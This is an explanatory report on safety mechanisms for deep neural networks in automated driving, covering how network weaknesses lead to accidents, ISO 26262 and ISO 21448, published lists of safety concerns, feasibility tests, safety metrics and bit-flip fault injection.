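# Safety mechanisms for deep neural networks: what they are and how to judge whether they reduce risk

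## Background: how a network's weakness leads to an accident

A safety mechanism for a deep neural network is a feasible method that addresses one or more of the network's safety concerns, which are underlying issues that may make a machine relying on the network dangerous or make its safety hard to judge. Researchers in automated driving gave the term this meaning between 2020 and 2022, but it also applies to aircraft, drones, robots and any other machine whose learned software interprets the surroundings or chooses how to move. Some mechanisms change how engineers train a network, some raise an alarm while it runs, and some replace its commands. Judging any of them requires knowing how a weakness in the network can lead to an injury, and at which points the sequence of events can stop before anyone is hurt.

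### What the network does

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them using adjustable weights, applies a fixed function (the activation function) to the result, and passes the output to the next layer. The output of the last layer is the network's prediction. In perception, the input is typically a camera image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, while a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. In control, the input is the machine's measured position and speed, or sometimes a camera image, and the output is a command such as a steering angle, brake pressure or rotor speed.

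No engineer writes the rule that turns pixels into boxes. Developers instead, as Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, describe the process, collect a large number of images xᵢ together with the right answers yᵢ, and adjust the weights θ so as to make those answers as probable as they can. In practice they minimise a sum called the loss:

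L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the right answer for image xᵢ. An image adds about 0.1 to the loss when this probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

This sum covers only the images in the collection, and nearly every image the car will meet lies outside it. A picture of one million pixels, with three colour values from 0 to 255 for each, can take 256^3,000,000 forms, a number more than seven million digits long. Most of these are meaningless noise, but nobody can specify which of the rest contain a pedestrian. Willers and colleagues give this as the reason for using a network, since no rule-based program could cover pedestrians in all their variety. The network is useful because this specification is missing, but for the same reason nobody can check the network against one. The training data do not provide the specification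 either. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that two networks can reach the same loss and still have quite different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

### From a weakness to an injury

Some cars have a camera behind the windscreen and a network that searches each frame for people. Other software applies the brakes if it calculates that the car is about to hit one of them. Carmakers sell this function as pedestrian automatic emergency braking. The US safety standard described in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) would require it on all new light vehicles. However, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze have left carmakers unsure whether, when and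 in what form the rule will take effect.

A small experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, shows how such a function can go wrong. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs of model year 2023 at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin moving across a crosswalk in the dark. They varied the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the mannequin wore black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, an arrangement that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Yet the Mazda did slow for plain black clothing, by 30% on an unlit road with low beams and by 84% under the brightest street lighting. The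 Honda also slowed for plain black if it had street lighting or high beams. The cameras, computers and brakes evidently worked, so the failure to slow came from the strips.

Kidd and Spivey's case study covered three cars with at most three trials per condition, and they ran no statistical tests. The American Automobile Association found a similar spread at night with standard high-visibility clothing, from better avoidance to complete loss of detection (AAA, 2025), even though the systems it tested avoided 60% of night-time impacts overall, up from none in 2019. Kidd and Spivey did not examine the software, and the fault may lie in the sensors, which included radar in two of their three cars. They suspect that the systems registered the strips as separate segments rather than as a human form, but they call the cause unclear.

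If a neural network caused the accident, though, the chain leading to it would have six links. The terms for the early links come from Willers and colleagues, and most of the others come from ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022).

1. Safety concern: an underlying issue in the network or its development. The training images, say, contained hardly anyone in reflective strips after dark.
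2. Functional insufficiency: the weakness that this leaves in the finished detector, which does not recognise a person whose outline the strips break up.
3. Triggering condition: the circumstance that activates the weakness. A road worker in such strips steps onto an unlit road ahead of the car.
4. Error: the wrong output. The detector returns no box for the worker. (ISO's term for this link is "output insufficiency".)
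5. Hazardous behaviour: what the whole car then does wrong, which is to keep its speed.
6. Harm: the worker's injuries.

The sequence can stop at several points. For example, the driver may brake, or a radar may detect the worker. ISO calls an insufficiency "single-point" if it leads to hazardous behaviour by itself, and "multiple-point" if it does so only together with the insufficiency of another component. An error can also be harmless by luck. Abrecht and colleagues imagine an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for a different sign with the same order, the car stops anyway. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a paper on highly automated driving, therefore distinguishes a network's error from the vehicle's failure and assigns them different remedies. Mechanisms inside the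 network reduce its insufficiencies, while mechanisms in the surrounding system stop an error from becoming a failure.

It is harder to trace an error back to its cause than to start with a concern and work out which errors it could produce. Low sun, a patterned coat or a sticker designed to fool the detector could each make it miss the same pedestrian, and a remedy for one need not help with the others. Abrecht and colleagues give this as a reason for starting with concerns rather than errors. A detector can also report an obstacle that isn't there. In ISO's example of a triggering condition, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Making a detector more likely to report obstacles may prevent some missed pedestrians but add some needless stops.

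A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour; here it is the car's unchecked approach to a person in its path. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Abrecht and colleagues treat it as the product of exposure and severity, so an event that happens once in a million kilometres and does a hundred units of damage carries the same risk as one that happens every ten thousand kilometres and does one unit. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which the designers intend the system to work, such as certain road types, speeds, weather and times of day. ISO defined the term for driving automation, but the idea also applies to an emergency brake. The road worker's death counts against the system if the maker claims that the brake works at night, but if the maker excludes darkness, the question is whether the system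 should have been active at all.

### When nothing has broken

Car engineers had a mature safety standard, ISO 26262, before cars used neural networks. The standard, whose vocabulary appears in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. The cause of a malfunction may be random, like a memory chip wearing out, or systematic, like a programming mistake. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from such malfunctions. In the braking example, it covers a severed camera cable or a computer that crashes.

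ISO 26262 does not cover a detector that misses people in reflective strips because it assumes that the intended function is itself safe and that danger comes only from departures from it. ISO 21448 covers cases in which every part works as designed but the result is still not good enough. Its subject is safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, such as the lack of a requirement that the detector find people in reflective strips. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera that resolves too little in the dark. ISO explicitly includes the insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence in SOTIF.

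This distinction matters when choosing a mechanism. A classic protection against broken hardware is to run the same program on two processors and compare the outputs cycle by cycle. ISO 26262 already warns that this check misses any failure that affects both processors in the same way. Two copies of one pedestrian detector are an extreme case because, given the same image, both miss the same road worker and their outputs match. Duplication therefore protects against a faulty chip but not against the problem with the strips.

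Some people object to having two standards. ISO concedes that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but defends the separation because they need different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that engineers must then keep two sets of documents consistent. Its more serious criticism concerns vehicles that watch the road themselves. For these, ISO 21448 suggests turning an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle into a performance requirement that engineers can verify for each component, but is vague about how to do it. Without that step, engineers can learn little from a detector's performance figure about how often the car will hit someone.

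### Nine concerns, five insufficiencies, fourteen concerns

ISO 21448 describes the sequence of causes that leads to an accident, but it does not list the weaknesses of neural networks. Three groups of engineers have tried to list them.

Willers and colleagues at the supplier Bosch listed nine safety concerns for perception networks (SC-1 to SC-9). Four are about data. The training images may represent the real world poorly (SC-1), for example because the cameras sat at a different angle or because some kinds of pedestrian hardly appear. The world also changes after training (SC-2). Abrecht and colleagues later gave the example of electric scooters, whose riders an older detector would generally classify as pedestrians. Test images may resemble training images too closely (SC-7), which happens when neighbouring frames of one video end up in both sets, and the detector's score is then too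 high. Annotators also make mistakes (SC-8), which distort both training and testing.

Another three belong to the network itself. Engineers cannot trace how it reaches an output (SC-3), which makes it hard to apply fault tree analysis, the standard method of reasoning from a failure back to its causes. Its confidence scores are unreliable (SC-5). Common designs tend to be overconfident, and those with one widely used activation function can give arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from anything in the training data. The network is also brittle (SC-6), and noise, weather, a slight rotation or a printed patch can change its output.

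The remaining concerns are unknown behaviour in rare critical situations (SC-4) and metrics that don't adequately account for safety (SC-9). Rare situations are a problem partly because a test engineer cannot just list them. A network responds to pixel values, not meaning, so a scene that is ordinary to a driver, such as a man wearing black with reflective strips, may be unusual to the detector.

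Sämann and colleagues, from the supplier Valeo and from Volkswagen, listed five insufficiencies of neural networks: a lack of generalisation (accuracy drops when a network trained on European cities is used in Asia), robustness (dirt or insects on the lens can cause errors), explainability, plausibility (the network reports a pedestrian of impossible size, or is highly confident and wrong) and efficiency. Efficiency matters for safety because the car keeps moving while the network computes. At 40 km/h a car covers about 11 metres a second, so if a correct detection arrives 0.3 seconds late, the car travels more than three metres further before it can brake. Sämann and colleagues attributed these insufficiencies to inherited causes, which come with the technology and which they accept as given, and acquired causes, which developers introduce through their choice of data, network design and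 training and can therefore influence.

Abrecht and colleagues, again at Bosch, revised the nine concerns after discussions with safety and domain experts. Their list has fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world, data, characteristics of the network, and analysis and evaluation. They wanted each group to match people in a company who could act on it. They therefore split SC-1 into four, since a data team can correct a mismatch between two camera types but nobody can write a complete description of every street. They also added two concerns. One covers side effects of choices made in building the model, because the original list had treated training as a black box. The other covers the gaps between what the developers intend, what they specify and what the network does.

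Abrecht and colleagues published the match between the table's first two columns. The match with the third column is based on the definitions and is looser.

| Willers and colleagues, 2020 | Abrecht and colleagues, 2024 | Nearest insufficiency in Sämann and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SC-1 Data a poor approximation of the real world | Split into four: limited specifiability of the ODD, insufficient coverage of it, data biases, domain mismatch | Generalisation |
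| SC-2 Distributional shift over time | Kept | Generalisation |
| SC-3 Incomprehensible behaviour | Kept | Explainability |
| SC-4 Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Kept | Generalisation, in part |
| SC-5 Unreliable confidence information | Extended to uncertainty in general | Plausibility, in part |
| SC-6 Brittleness | Kept | Robustness |
| SC-7 Test and training data not separate enough | Kept, as "leakage" | None |
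| SC-8 Dependence on labelling quality | Kept | None |
| SC-9 Metrics that neglect safety | Extended | None |
| None | Side effects of model building | None (an acquired cause) |
| None | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | None |
| None | No separate concern; late output comes under evaluation | Efficiency |

The lists agree most on what goes wrong inside the network and least on testing, where Sämann and colleagues have no counterpart to three of the nine concerns. Much of the disagreement arises because Sämann and colleagues describe the weakness itself, whereas the Bosch engineers mostly describe where it came from. The agreement between the two Bosch lists is not independent confirmation, since two engineers worked on both. All three lists come from expert reasoning, not accident counts, and none ranks its entries by the harm they do. An engineer can use them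 to decide where to look for problems, but not to determine whether, say, brittleness kills more people than bad labels.

The definitions of a concern also differ. Willers and colleagues define it as either the root of a functional insufficiency or a feature that makes safety hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues define it only as the source of an insufficiency, but they keep entries that do not fit this definition. For example, a leaky test set hides how bad a detector is at finding pedestrians without making it any worse. The older, two-part definition is better for judging mechanisms because it allows for methods whose whole benefit is revealing a weakness.

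### Networks outside the lists

A later specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers machine learning in road vehicles generally but does not cover deep neural networks in detail, so the lists are still useful. Their scope is narrow, though. Abrecht and colleagues limit theirs to perception networks that learn from labelled data or from labels derived automatically, keep no memory between frames, and do not feed their outputs back into their inputs. A pedestrian detector that examines each frame separately fits this description well, but one that combines several frames fits less well because an error in one frame can persist into the next.

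Control networks fit these conditions even less well. When a network steers a robot or a drone, each command changes what the sensors pick up next, and a small error can lead the machine into situations that were not in the training data. Poor coverage and brittleness still apply, but a list made for single images does not include errors that build on one another. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end driving networks, which go from sensor data to a driving command or planned path in one step, raise additional challenges. One of these follows from the six links above. If such a network produces no box for the road worker even when it works properly, an engineer cannot find the error by looking for a missing box, and may first notice it when the car fails to brake.

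## Deciding whether a method counts as a safety mechanism

Engineers who learn that their pedestrian detector misses road workers in reflective strips could collect more night-time images, retrain the network with a different loss, study which pixels it relies on, or add a component that slows the car when an image looks unfamiliar. Researchers in automated driving use the term "safety mechanism" for all four. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, only the added component could qualify. Readers of a safety document need to know which meaning it uses, because the term can refer to a part of the car or to work an engineer did during development.

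### The broad definition

The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021; book chapter 2022) calls a method a safety mechanism if it "addresses one or several safety concerns in a feasible manner". The survey has 41 authors from 16 organisations, including Bosch, Volkswagen, BMW and several German universities.

The vocabulary comes from a German research project called KI-Absicherung, or "AI safeguarding". According to Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, the project aimed to make the safety of AI functions for highly automated driving provable. Its test case was a detector that finds pedestrians in single camera or lidar (laser scanner) frames. The German economics ministry funded Sämann and colleagues' work in the project, and in 2020 they were already using "safety mechanism" for anything that reduces a network's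 insufficiencies. Sämann and Schwalbe then helped write the introduction to the 2021 survey, where the definition appears.

Reading "addresses" as something weaker than "reduces" fits the survey better. On that reading, calling a method a safety mechanism is no evidence that it makes anything safer. Houben and colleagues assess effectiveness separately, using safety metrics, so a method can be a safety mechanism before anyone knows whether it works. If "addresses" meant "reduces", nobody could speak of an ineffective safety mechanism, and the survey would have to drop many of its entries. It includes pruning, for example, although Houben and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had mostly tested pruning's effect on robustness with image classifiers and small datasets.

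"One or several" concerns means that a mechanism may leave most of a network's weaknesses untouched. Temperature scaling, a simple way to correct overconfidence, shows how narrow the effect can be. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Engineers divide every raw score by the same number T, which they choose using images that the network has not trained on:

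p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

If the raw scores are 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "background", the network's confidence in "pedestrian" is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. Changing T never changes which class scores highest, so it doesn't help the network find pedestrians it would otherwise mistake for background. It can affect braking only through software that uses the confidence score, and that effect can be harmful. If the car brakes only for detections above 0.9, raising T from 1 to 2 in this example prevents the car from braking unless someone also lowers the threshold. Houben and colleagues conclude that a safety argument for a complex system will often need a variety of mechanisms, because most mechanisms target a single insufficiency.

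The safety mechanisms that Sämann and colleagues describe include changes to the network, methods that measure a safety-relevant property of the data or the network, and improvements that engineers make in response to those measurements. They define the class by its goal, which leaves open whether an analysis still counts if no improvement follows. They left it to future work to establish which mechanism mitigates which insufficiency.

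### The narrower ISO terms

CCAM Taxonomy's *Safety mechanism* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated transport, gives the definition from ISO 26262. A safety mechanism is a technical solution, implemented by electrical or electronic functions or by other technologies, that detects and mitigates faults, tolerates them, or controls or avoids failures. The mechanism's purpose is to maintain the intended function or to bring the car into a safe state and keep it there. A typical example is running the same program on two processors and comparing the outputs. A larger training set does not qualify because it is not a technical solution inside the car that responds to a fault.

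ISO 26262 also has a broader term, "safety measure", which CCAM Taxonomy's *Safety measure* (2025) defines as an activity or technical solution that avoids or controls systematic failures, detects or controls random hardware failures, or mitigates the harm from either. Every safety mechanism is a safety measure, but a review meeting or a coding rule can be a measure without being a mechanism. Most of the methods in the survey by Houben and colleagues would be safety measures at best, not safety mechanisms.

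Even a monitor that runs in the car doesn't fit the ISO 26262 definition of a safety mechanism neatly, because a detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) nevertheless presents its monitor, FAME, as a safety mechanism under that standard. FAME checks an AI component's outputs during operation against rules that engineers have written in a formal language. Classifying it this way requires treating an unsafe output as a failure whatever its cause. That is a reasonable extension, but such a monitor can still enforce only the rules that engineers have been able to write. For example, a rule about the size of bounding boxes around pedestrians cannot catch a missing box, but a rule that a pedestrian must not vanish between two frames might, provided the detector found the person at least once.

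ISO's 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, avoids some of this difficulty by extending both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard for systems that are unsafe even though nothing is broken. ISO (2024) uses the term "risk reduction measures" for measures taken in design and in operation. It uses "safety mechanism" when distinguishing networks that provide a function from networks that protect some other function. A network in the second role raises safety concerns of its own. For example, a learned monitor may be unreliable on the same dark, unfamiliar images as the detector it checks.

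The specification also has a clause on what ISO calls "architectural and development measures". The August 2024 draft listed data augmentation, confidence calibration and maps of the pixels that influenced an output under "training safety measures", and monitoring under a separate heading. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation among the specification's recommended mitigation measures. ISO's wider term "measure" therefore covers roughly what Houben and colleagues mean by "mechanism".

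None of these terms has a final definition. In February 2026, ISO marked the 2024 specification for revision. ISO's new project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026 and is intended to define the vocabulary for a series of standards. The ISO 26262 vocabulary, ISO (2018), has been due for revision since July 2024. A safety document should therefore state which definition it follows and the year of that definition.

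### What the broad word hides

One drawback of calling a development activity a safety mechanism is that it has no diagnostic coverage figure. For hardware, this figure is the share of an element's failure rate that a mechanism detects or controls. If a memory chip fails 100 times in a billion hours and a check catches 90 of those failures, the coverage is 90%. Data augmentation has no such figure because it affects the network's weights before the car leaves the factory and doesn't detect or control failures on the road.

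A list of mechanisms can also make a car seem to have more layers of protection than it does. Suppose a safety document lists augmentation, adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), calibration and a monitor. The first three all act on the same detector, so the monitor is the only separate layer behind it. If the detector misses 2 of every 100 pedestrians in a test, that 2% already includes whatever augmentation and adversarial training achieved, and subtracting their benefits again would count them twice. If the monitor then catches half of the misses and the car brakes in time in each case, 1 pedestrian in 100 remains undetected.

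Finally, the ISO definition specifies a result for the car, either continued function or a safe state. The definition by Houben and colleagues does not, so a monitor that only sends its alarms to a log file can satisfy it.

The narrow definition would be a poor guide on its own, because an engineer who considered only ISO 26262 mechanisms would overlook most ways of making the detector miss fewer people in the first place. The broad definition is more useful for neural networks, but only if each mechanism comes with a statement of when it acts and what it does. The rest of this discussion uses the broad definition.

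### When a method acts and what it does

Schwalbe sorts methods by the concern they target, the thing they change and the stage of development at which engineers apply them. She also separates methods that prevent the causes of errors from methods that catch errors. For judging a mechanism it helps to divide its possible functions a little further:

- Prevention makes the network less likely to produce the error. It acts on the early links of the chain from safety concern to harm.
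- Detection leaves the error in place but raises an alert, and it protects someone only if the car has a fallback, such as braking.
- Tolerance keeps the system's combined output usable although one component is wrong.
- Explanation shows people how the network reached its output. It can protect a road user only through what those people do next.

Most of the examples in the table come from Sämann and colleagues, who arrange their mechanisms by stage of the development process. The functions and the matches with safety concerns are interpretations, since their paper does not make those links.

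| Stage | Example | Function | Concern it addresses | Active while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Adding rotated, cropped and noisy copies of training images | Prevents | Brittleness | No |
| Architecture | Combining camera and lidar, so that one can register a person whom the other misses | Tolerates | Brittleness of a single sensor's perception | Yes |
| Training | A loss that penalises missed pedestrians more heavily if they are in the car's path | Prevents | Mismatch between what developers intend and what they specify | No |
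| Post-processing | Temperature scaling | Prevents | Unreliable confidence | Yes, as a fixed number |
| Testing | An expert's review of heat maps | Explains | Incomprehensible behaviour | No |
| Operation | A detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which makes the car slow down | Detects | Insufficient coverage of the operating conditions | Yes |
| Maintenance | Adapting the network to a new camera | Prevents | Domain mismatch | No |

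Engineers can choose a method at one stage and have it take effect at another. For example, they decide on sensor fusion while designing the network, but it helps when a car is on the road and one of its sensors misses a person. Some methods are also used at several stages. Houben and colleagues note that developers routinely rotate and shift images for training and can use the same alterations to generate test cases. Training on these images may make the network less brittle, while testing on them only shows how brittle it is, and the value of the tests depends on what developers do about the results.

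Sources also differ in how they classify methods. Sämann and colleagues put heat maps under testing, ISO's draft put them under training, and Schwalbe lists attention heat maps both as an output to design into a network and as a tool for checking it afterwards. A label such as "training measure" is therefore weak evidence of what a method did in a given project. The method's function is a better guide because it determines which benefit to look for. A method that prevents errors should reduce their number, while one that detects errors should reduce the number that go unnoticed.

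For the maintenance stage, Sämann and colleagues suggested methods for adapting a network to a new sensor but recommended none for objects that change their appearance or appear for the first time, such as a new kind of vehicle. Teaching the network a new class must not make it worse at recognizing the old ones, so even a simple update requires repeating the tests of pedestrian detection.

### The feasibility test

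Houben and colleagues give no threshold for "in a feasible manner". In a car, the most obvious limit is time. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in vehicles, describes latency as a longstanding engineering challenge whenever machine learning becomes part of a larger system. If the detector and the mechanism run one after the other on the same processor, the condition is

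t_detector + t_mechanism ≤ t_available

Suppose a camera delivers 20 frames a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one, and the detector needs 35. A monitor that takes 10 milliseconds fits in the remaining time, but Monte Carlo dropout takes too long. It estimates uncertainty by running the network repeatedly on the same image, with a different random selection of units switched off each time, and checking how much the results disagree. Twenty runs, one after another, would take 700 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels almost 8 metres. Running them in parallel on more processors can shorten the wait, but adds cost, heat and power consumption.

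These times must be measured on the vehicle's own computer, because a workstation with a large graphics card may be many times faster. The longest running time matters more than the average. A monitor that checks each detected person separately might take 10 milliseconds on an empty road and 40 on a crowded crossing, and would then be late when the car has the most people to avoid.

Methods that engineers apply before deployment can take longer to run, but they can be infeasible for other reasons. Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some set. It needs formal descriptions of that set and of the property to prove, and hardly anyone can supply them for "images containing a pedestrian". Sämann and colleagues add that the verification methods of 2020 did not scale to the networks then in use. A method that depends on labels is infeasible if nobody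 can produce those labels reliably. Houben and colleagues raise this doubt about active learning, in which an algorithm selects the next images for people to label. They write that it is unclear whether human labellers can work well with the image sections that some of these algorithms select.

A monitor also needs the system to have a feasible response to its alarms. Slowing down may be sensible on a city street but dangerous in fast motorway traffic, and a drone over a crowd cannot safely switch off its rotors. A monitor fails the test in any conditions where no acceptable response exists, however quickly and accurately it raises the alarm.

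### Borderline cases

A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. One way to make it is to cover small patches of the image, one at a time, and record how far the "pedestrian" score falls. Sämann and colleagues describe how an expert might discover from a heat map that a detector relies on only part of a person's body and would miss a pedestrian when a parked car hides that part. If nobody changes anything in response, the heat map has addressed incomprehensible behaviour only in a weak sense, but it still counts as a safety mechanism on a generous reading of the definition.

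A better rule is to treat the heat map as one part of a mechanism and the decision it informs as the other. The team might agree in advance that if the detector relies on heads alone, they will add images of partly hidden pedestrians and retrain it. Under this rule, a review that finds no problem can still count if a bad finding would have delayed the release. The method must also be sound. Schwalbe requires any method of producing evidence to be appropriate for the purpose, known to work and correctly applied, and a plausible-looking heat map does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

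Pruning removes weights or whole filters that contribute little to a network's output. It does not by itself make a network better at detecting pedestrians. Sämann and colleagues still count it as a safety mechanism because they treat inefficiency as an insufficiency, but in the list by Abrecht and colleagues it would qualify only where the network's output would otherwise arrive too late. Suppose a pedestrian detector has 50 milliseconds to run, and pruning cuts its running time from 35 to 20. If the team then adds a second detector that also takes 20 milliseconds, the two take 40 together and stay within the limit. The mechanism is then the pair, and the fair comparison is with the original unpruned network. Comparing the pair with a single pruned network would hide any damage from pruning, and Houben and colleagues warn in their survey that naive pruning can reduce robustness. The gain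 from the second detector may also be small, since networks that learn the same task tend to make mistakes on the same images. A second network that uses a different sensor is more promising.

Whether a larger training set addresses a safety concern depends on what the new images contain. Suppose a detector makes errors on people wearing reflective strips after dark, and only 50 of its one million training images show such people. Doubling the set with more of the same mixture raises the 50 to about 100. Adding 5,000 images of such people enlarges the set by only half a percent but gives the detector about a hundred times as many examples of them. Adding these targeted images is a safety mechanism in the broad sense, while doubling the set is general development work until someone states which concern it addresses.

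Active learning can help choose new images when the team doesn't know what is missing. Many algorithms select the images the network is most uncertain about, which has considerably improved accuracy in image classification. This approach can fail here because a detector that is confident the road ahead is empty will not flag an image with a road worker in it.

The last case is a defence that is too slow for the vehicle's computer. Monte Carlo dropout failed as a monitor in the example above, but the same team could run it overnight on recorded drives, where 700 milliseconds per image is acceptable. People could then label the images on which the runs disagree for the next round of training. Used this way, the method prevents errors instead of detecting them. Whether a method is feasible therefore depends on where it is used.

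Developers can do something similar with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks. If the networks run one after another, the running time grows in proportion to their number. To avoid this, developers can train a single smaller network to imitate the ensemble, which is called distillation, and put only the imitator in the car. Houben and colleagues point out that the imitator performs worse than the ensemble. A team that uses distillation therefore has to test the imitator, because the ensemble's results are for a system that isn't in the car.

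### A claim that someone can test

Whether a method deserves the name matters less than whether its supporters can say what it is supposed to achieve. "Augmentation improves robustness" gives a tester nothing to refute. A testable claim has this form:

> This mechanism reduces this kind of error, under these conditions, by this much, at this cost.

The claim for the targeted images might read as follows, with invented figures: "Adding 5,000 night-time images of people wearing reflective strips to the training set reduces the share of such people whom the detector misses within 40 metres from 30% to 10%, on unlit roads and at speeds up to 40 km/h. The labelling takes six weeks, and the vehicle brakes needlessly one additional time per 10,000 kilometres."

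The mechanism has to include everything that produces the benefit, so a claim about a monitor must also name the car's response to an alarm. The kind of error should be one that can lead to harm. For a monitor, that is a miss that raises no alarm, since the monitor does not change how often the detector misses someone. The conditions should lie within the operational design domain (ODD), and the conclusion applies only under those conditions, so the claim above does not cover rain. The size of the reduction should be stated by giving the error rates with and without the mechanism. Halving the errors could mean going from 30% to 15% or from 0.02% to 0.01%, and the first prevents 1,500 times as many misses per encounter. The claim should also state the money and computing time the mechanism needs and any new errors it causes, such as needless braking.

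Methods that only reveal weaknesses need a small change to the form. A heat-map review may reduce the number of flawed detectors that reach the road, even though it does not make the detector miss fewer people. To test for this reduction, a team could train some detectors to rely on a misleading cue, such as the crosswalk markings under a pedestrian's feet, mix them with sound ones, and count how many of each the reviewers reject.

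## Choosing a safety metric and a comparison

To test the claim that a mechanism reduces missed pedestrians from 30% to 10%, an engineer needs a quantity to count, called a safety metric, and a system to compare with. Researchers have given the term "safety metric" several meanings, and some of the numbers they call safety metrics have no demonstrated connection with injuries.

### What "safety metric" can mean

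Houben and colleagues use the term "safety metric" most broadly, to mean anything that assesses how well a mechanism mitigates a safety concern. They don't prescribe a formula, so the share of pedestrians that a detector misses would count.

Sämann and colleagues reserve the term "safety metric" for quantities, such as heat maps or uncertainty maps, that engineers compute using the network's internals. They distinguish these from prediction quality metrics, which compare the network's outputs with the right answers, efficiency metrics, such as running time and memory, and data metrics, which describe the dataset. By this definition, the share of missed pedestrians is a prediction quality metric rather than a safety metric, although it relates much more directly to injuries than a heat map does. Internal measures can still be useful because they may expose a weakness that no test image has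 triggered. But someone has to show that the internal measure correlates with errors, and in 2020 Sämann and colleagues described safety metrics of their kind as "hardly researched".

The metrics in ISO 26262 concern hardware failures, not a network's mistakes. They are the most settled of the three kinds of safety metric. This report uses "safety metric" in the broad sense, which includes the hardware metrics as a special case.

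### How ISO 26262 counts hardware failures

Engineers state the failure rate of an electronic part in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. In terms of failure rates λ, a mechanism's diagnostic coverage is:

DC = λ_controlled / λ_total

Suppose a chip fails at 100 FIT, and each of these failures would by itself stop the emergency brake from working. A mechanism with 99% coverage leaves 1 FIT. The standard calls this remainder the residual fault rate, λ_RF, and uses λ_SPF for the rate of single-point faults, which no mechanism covers at all. As *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* sets out, the single-point fault metric combines the two:

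SPFM = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

For the chip alone, this is 1 − (0 + 1)/100, or 99%. If the design gains a second chip that also fails at 100 FIT, of which 20 are dangerous, and that has no safety mechanism, the single-point fault metric falls to 1 − (20 + 1)/200, or 89.5%, because it describes the whole design. The diagnostic coverage of the first chip's mechanism is still 99%, since it describes only that mechanism on that chip.

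Two further metrics accompany it. The latent fault metric concerns faults, such as a broken checking circuit, that do no harm alone but can stay undetected until another fault occurs. The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures is the absolute rate, per hour, at which hardware failures would violate the safety goal.

The targets depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which rises from A to D with the severity of the possible injury, the exposure to the situation and the difficulty of controlling it. Two unofficial guides, *SG- Safety Goal* and *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, give these values for the upper three levels:

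| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | 90% | 60% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | 97% | 80% | below 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | 99% | 90% | below 10 FIT |

The percentages and the absolute rate can lead to different conclusions. For one of its automotive communication chips, Texas Instruments (2021) estimated 19.08 FIT of safety-related failures, of which 3.67 FIT remained after the diagnostics it assumed. That is well under 10 FIT, but the single-point fault metric was 80.75%, below even the ASIL B target. (The targets apply to a complete function, so neither figure shows whether a car with this chip complies.) Conversely, adding safety-related parts that only fail harmlessly raises the percentage without preventing any dangerous failures. The standard therefore uses both kinds of number, and both are worth using for neural networks too.

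### Where the method transfers: flipping bits in a network

The chips that run neural networks suffer random faults. For example, a neutron from cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory or in a processor. The damage depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit of the weight 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth.

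Testers can cause such faults deliberately by flipping a random bit, running the network on an image and comparing the output with the undisturbed one. If the output is wrong and nothing has crashed, they record a silent data corruption. The method works because the testers know the full set of faults they are sampling from. For example, a network with one million 32-bit weights has exactly 32 million possible single-bit weight faults. Testing every possible fault is impractical for a complex automotive chip, as *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) points out, but a random sample is enough. *TreeFI* (2026) improves the sampling by grouping weights of similar size, since the same flip does different damage to different values.

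Simulated faults only approximate real ones. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes the alternative of putting the chip in a particle beam, which represents real conditions better but gives little insight into how a fault spreads inside the chip.

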